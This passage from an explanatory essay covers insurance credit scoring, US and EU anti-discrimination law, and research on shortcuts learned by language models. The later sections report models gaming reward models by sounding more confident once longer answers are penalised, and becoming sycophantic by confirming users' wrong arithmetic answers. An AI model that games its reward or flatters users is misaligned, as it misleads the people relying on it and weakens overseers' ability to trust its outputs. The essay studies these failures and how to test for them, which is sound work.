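The same issue arose with race. In a study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), more than a quarter of African Americans had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% in the highest tenth. The scores predicted claims within each racial group, so they were not just a proxy for race. Some officials replied that discrimination had helped cause the low scores, and that its victims should not also have to pay higher premiums because of it.

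The resulting laws mostly restrict the scores without banning them. A model law that 29 states have adopted in whole or part lists circumstances in which insurers should make exceptions, including serious illness, the death of a spouse, divorce and military deployment overseas. It also counts several enquiries from mortgage lenders within 30 days as one, because officials thought shopping around for a loan was sensible. Only two bans passed after long legislative debate, one on car insurance in Massachusetts and one on home insurance in Maryland.

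Many Americans seem to reason like these officials. In a national survey reported in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat found that people sharply distinguished fair from unfair kinds of data, even when told that the data predict insurance claims or loan defaults.

### The case for charging people what they cost

Insurers have a serious argument for basing prices on scores. Suppose half of a company's drivers have low scores and cost it an average of $1,200 a year, while the other half have high scores and cost it $800. If everyone pays $1,000, each driver with a high score, including some who are poor, pays $200 towards other people's claims.

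The company also can't easily ignore the scores by itself. A rival that uses them can offer high-scoring drivers $850. Once those drivers leave, the first company has only the drivers who cost more to insure and must charge them $1,200. A regulator who wants a single price therefore has to impose it on all insurers.

In 2006, polls in Oregon suggested that voters would ban the use of credit scores in insurance, but the industry turned public opinion with a $5 million campaign arguing that people with good scores should not subsidise those with bad ones.

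Business advocates add that accurate pricing can help the people restrictions are meant to protect. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, warns that limits on insurance scores could raise premiums in disadvantaged communities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that more data makes it possible to score people without a conventional credit history. These are interested parties, but their concern is reasonable. A ban on insurance scores would take a discount away from poor people with good scores, and insurers might put more weight on postcodes instead.

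An accurate forecast shows how much a driver will probably cost an insurer, but not whether someone whose score fell after an illness should bear that cost. Insurance exists partly to spread the cost of bad luck. Regulators have objected much less to devices that record how hard drivers brake, probably because most people think dangerous drivers deserve to pay more.

### How much accuracy counts in law

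In the United States, Regulation B allows a credit scoring system to use an applicant's age as a predictive input if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and age doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. To meet that standard, the lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, develop it to judge creditworthiness for legitimate business purposes, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and recheck it periodically. Scoring applicants by race is unlawful, however strong the statistical evidence.

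The definition does not require anybody to know why an input predicts repayment. A lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons. Under the official commentary, these must be the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. An applicant can therefore learn that an old car counted against her without learning why, which is close to Miller's position in Florida.

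The EU was stricter about the use of sex in insurance pricing. A 2004 directive banned insurers from charging men and women different prices, but allowed member states to make an exception if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

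The Court reasoned that, under the directive, men and women were in comparable situations, so an exception with no time limit would defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. Although the Court did not say that the statistics were wrong, an accurate correlation between sex and claims was therefore not enough to justify different prices.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep using an input that correlates with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. For example, car insurers can charge more for a large engine, even if men drive more powerful cars on average. This condition resembles the check on whether the bank's district predicts default within each group.

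### Disparate impact after 2026

A ban on using race as an input does not prevent a bank from using districts that reveal it. American law has dealt with this through disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. In lending, Regulation B included this principle from 1977 as the "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

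Under that test, a lender could defend a harmful policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful alternative would meet that need equally well. The old commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft, which would exclude more women and minority applicants but was probably lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. Accuracy could support a lender's defence, but the lender could still lose if an equally good, less harmful alternative existed. Such an alternative may not be hard to find, since developers can often train many models with nearly equal accuracy.

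The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, abolished the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that the new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected traits, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of those traits. On this reading, a bank would probably not be breaking the rule if its model could no longer use race but, without anyone intending it, learned the same information from districts.

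Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias sued over the rule in May. They argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that the Supreme Court has read the same words in employment law as covering discriminatory effects. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in October. When the CFPB issued the rule, Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the agency's interpretation.

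Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction since an April 2025 executive order required them to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). But Leung (2026), who writes about compliance, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact in lending, so a model that satisfies federal regulators could be unlawful there.

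### Data and accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

When Article 15 of the EU's AI Act begins to apply, it will require developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include most models that score people's creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. The setting matters, since a network in Yang and colleagues' study was fair in California but not in Boston.

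Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which would help the bank that does not know which group its borrowers belong to. Meeting these duties does not exempt anyone from discrimination law, so an accurate model that charged women more than men for life insurance would still be unlawful. Car insurance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties would not apply to a model that only sets car premiums.

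## Do the same tests work for language models?

Most of the models discussed so far take a fixed kind of input, such as 46 facts about a patient or the pixels of an X-ray, and return a number or a label. A language model takes almost any text and writes more text. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a large collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Like the pneumonia models, a language model relies on correlations, but its correlations are harder to list and judge.

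A language model has no short list of inputs to check, because anything in a passage can influence its answer, including a single word, the word order, a stray tag or an opinion the user mentions. Its uses are also open-ended. A hospital uses a pneumonia model to assess pneumonia, but people use the same language model to check sums, summarise contracts and write birthday poems. A correlation that helps with one of these tasks may do harm in another.

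Training also differs in that developers often use reinforcement learning in the later stages. The model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces steps that contributed nothing. If the model happened to search the web before giving a correct answer, it becomes more likely to search in similar circumstances, whether or not the search helped. Later rounds then contain more searches to reward, so a slight tendency to search can become a strong one.

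### A tag that triggers a web search

Many language models now work as agents, which means that they can use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent to pick a tool for the wrong reason. (This is not the team that studied fairness in medical images.)

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, where a web search is useful, and half were mathematics problems from DeepMath, where running Python code helps. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and to none of the mathematics problems. One cue looked like a reference to a web index, another was the tag "[REFERENCE]", and the third was an instruction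 to put the final answer between two markers. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

The researchers then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath and some from GSM8K, a set of school problems that the model had not trained on. The table shows how often the model searched the web.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
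|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index reference | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

A developer who checked only the answers could easily miss this. On GSM8K, the web index reference raised the search rate by 39 percentage points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the model can solve the problem without using the search results. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

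In these runs, the cue appeared only with factual questions. Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the training questions with the answer-format instruction were factual. The figures below show how many percentage points the search rate rose when they added the instruction to a mathematics problem.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
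| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut is clear at 80% and above and almost absent at 70% and below. But each row comes from one short run of 30 training steps, with one cue and one fairly small model, so developers shouldn't treat 70% as a safe limit. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues and longer training.

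When they added programming cues to the mathematics problems instead, the model did not learn to run Python on factual questions. They think this is because it never got much better at mathematics. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

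Yang and colleagues conclude that a model may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. That would be worrying, because progress would not remove the problem. So far the evidence is a comparison between one task the model learned and one it did not.

Their remedy is to score each decision to use a tool as well as the final answer. During training, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. The total reward was

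(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls),

so two needless searches cancelled out a correct answer. With this reward, none of the three cues raised the search rate on mathematics problems by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not suffer overall. These results are for problems that never need a search, so they don't show whether the model still searched when it should. The method also relies on the judge, which may have shortcuts of its own.

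### Sentence patterns and subjects

Language models can also pick up cues in a prompt that nobody would notice. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions often have this pattern, a model may learn to associate it with geography. In the paper's example, a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answers "France".

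To test this, Shaib and colleagues trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of link, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with five versions of each prompt, using either the usual pattern for that kind of link or one from another kind. These are the results for the largest instruction-trained version, which has 13 billion weights:

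| Version of the prompt | Correct with the usual pattern | Correct with another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same grammatical order | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Together, the results help rule out two other explanations. A model that had memorised that Paris goes with France would do well in both columns, and one that relied on the meaning of the words would do badly with antonyms. This model did well with antonyms and badly with an unfamiliar pattern, which suggests that it relied on the pattern. But it mostly failed when the words were nonsense, so it didn't rely on the pattern alone.

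Some of the drop came from the experiment's design. Shaib and colleagues worded every statement neutrally to avoid giving away the subject, using sentences like "Paris has a fundamental association with France". A place has associations with many things, so the sentence pattern was one of the few clues to which association the prompt was about. A person who had learned from the same statements might well have used the pattern too.

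They also tested models as their developers had released them. They asked the models to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, and replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

These results are weaker evidence. Shaib and colleagues could not check which patterns each model had seen in training, so they counted an example's pattern as familiar if the model answered the original wording correctly. A model that gets a prompt right will usually get it right again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, and one that gets it wrong will often get it wrong again. A gap between the two groups is therefore likely even without a shortcut. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know whether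 either model trained on the data in question. They also tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the results are little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### What reward models reward

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a letter of condolence is any good. For tasks like this, developers train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as people would. They show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and fit the reward model to those choices. The usual formula, given in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), is

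P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. An answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of the time.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the choices record which answer people preferred but not why. If people often prefer longer answers because those tend to be more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists other features that reward models can mistake for quality, including needless detail, formatting, cautious wording and agreement with the user (sycophancy). *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya et al., 2024) gives the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a tidy bulleted outline with little analysis, because people had tended to choose answers with lists.

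*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured such preferences in five reward models, most of them close to the best available. The length test gave each model a wrong answer and a correct answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in a padded version, so any difference in results between the versions was due to the padding.

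The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Even when both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher.

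### Why training against the score weakens it

A reward model with these flaws may still agree with people most of the time on ordinary answers. The trouble starts when developers train a language model to score highly, because this changes the answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result for this kind of training, in which the ideal trained model writes answer y to request x with a probability proportional to

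(probability before training) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the score and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

An invented example shows how this affects a correlation. Suppose a model can correctly answer half the questions in a set. It writes long answers to 80% of those questions and to 20% of the others, and padding never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Initially, 80% of long answers are correct, so length is a fairly good sign of quality. Now suppose the reward model gives long answers one extra point and otherwise scores all answers equally.

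With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e², or about 7.4. The model now writes long answers to 97% of the questions it gets right and 65% of those it gets wrong, so only 60% of its long answers are correct. With β = 0.25, nearly all its answers are long, and 52% of the long ones are correct. The model still gets half the questions right, but length is now almost useless for predicting whether an answer is correct. The same thing happens when loan applicants rearrange their credit lines to improve a score, except that here the change comes from the training procedure.

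Removing one preference from the reward can shift the problem elsewhere, much as suppressing one cue did in the pictures of cars. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended. But the model also worded its answers more confidently and got fewer open trivia questions right, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Neither problem appeared without the penalty, so the penalty caused both. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to gain reward through confident wording instead of length. Some of the accuracy may also have been lost because shorter answers leave less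 room for working things out.

Testers usually check such a correction by running the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on that set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature or went too far and made answers worse. This is true even if the testers know the real quality of every answer in the set, because the damage appears only in the answers the language model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

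### Mentions of ambiance in restaurant reviews

Developers can also try to remove shortcuts without labelled answers. One way is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request, or trains it on answers that agree with each other. Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) trained specific faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, then tested seven of these methods on them.

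One of these faults was a shortcut for judging restaurant reviews. In the training data, every positive review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and no negative review did, so the models learned to rate a review as positive if it mentioned ambiance. Africa and Mani used 4,279 reviews with the reverse pattern to measure how often each model followed the shortcut before and after consistency training.

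Consistency training had no systematic effect on reliance on the shortcut, which fell in about half of 173 runs across the various methods. A method that trains the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue reduced it in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 13 percentage points over all 20, but this could be due to chance. A related method that matches the network's internal activations reduced it in only 6 of 20. The largest models showed signs of improvement, but very few runs tested them.

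This is likely because a model that relies on the word "ambiance" already answers consistently. The word is still in the review when the model is asked again or asked to answer in another format, so it gives the same rating. Consistent answers are therefore not evidence that the correlation is stable.

Sycophancy got worse. Africa and Mani had created it with about 20 arithmetic examples in which the model confirmed a user's proposed answer, which was always right. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. In a further test, the researchers used the same reward model as Lamparth and colleagues to choose the best of several answers, then trained the models on the chosen answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The average increase was small, at 1.5 percentage points, but an outside reward model had failed to correct an obvious fault. Models trained on human preferences before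 the experiment were less affected. In one comparison, the five methods that use a model's own answers as labels raised sycophancy by about 20 points in a model without this training and left it almost unchanged in the version with it.

### Which tests a developer can run today

We can still ask what a prediction is for when a language model has a settled use. For example, a bulleted format suits a packing list better than an essay on Napoleon. Agreement with the user matters more. If users propose the right answer 90% of the time, a model that always agrees is right 90% of the time, but it can't check their answers because it never catches a mistake. A company that uses a language model only to sort restaurant reviews can apply this test as a hospital would. The developer of a general assistant can't, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. The developer can judge narrower decisions,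 such as when to search the web, but no method yet covers the model as a whole.

Stability is in some ways easier to test for language models than for image models, because anyone can edit a prompt. A developer can run the same questions with and without a suspected cue, as Yang and colleagues did, and record both the model's answers and what it does before giving them. For a reward model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two language models against the corrected score, or selecting their best-scoring answers, and then measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They prove that tests on the newly produced answers can separate a real correction from a failed one, provided the testers track the features the bias might move to. But both kinds of test will miss a cue that nobody suspects. There is also no agreed list of settings in which a general assistant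 must work, and outsiders usually can't see the training data.

Inspection works for some simple cues. To find how a reward model represents hedging, Fein and colleagues recorded its internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each new set of activations h:

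h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This greatly reduced the biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers, without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test of reward models. It was much less effective for sycophancy and for preferences for a particular language model's style, neither of which seems to correspond to a single direction.

Another option is to build a readable reward model, which scores an answer on a list of named qualities and adds up the scores with visible weights. *From Constitutions to Control* describes one fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma, which was following written principles for Anthropic's Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted model gave it a positive weight. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could require it to be zero or negative, much as a doctor could redraw the asthma curve. Penalising sycophancy made the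 scores less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Only the reward model is readable, though. The language model trained against it still has billions of weights, and nobody has a reliable way to list the correlations it uses.

Fairness is the hardest of the four to test. If a bank uses a language model to approve or reject loans, it can compare error rates between groups as it would for any other model. It can also change only the applicant's sex in the text and see whether the decision changes. Neither test is enough for open-ended advice, which often has no correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. A user's name, dialect or school can also reveal a trait even after the tester changes the word that states it. A readable reward model may help keep some discrimination out of training, because it is less able to learn a bias that depends on information missing from its list of qualities.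 *From Constitutions to Control* studies this for gender discrimination, but it concerns what the reward model learns from people's choices. A language model can also pick up prejudices from the documents it trained on before anyone scored its answers.
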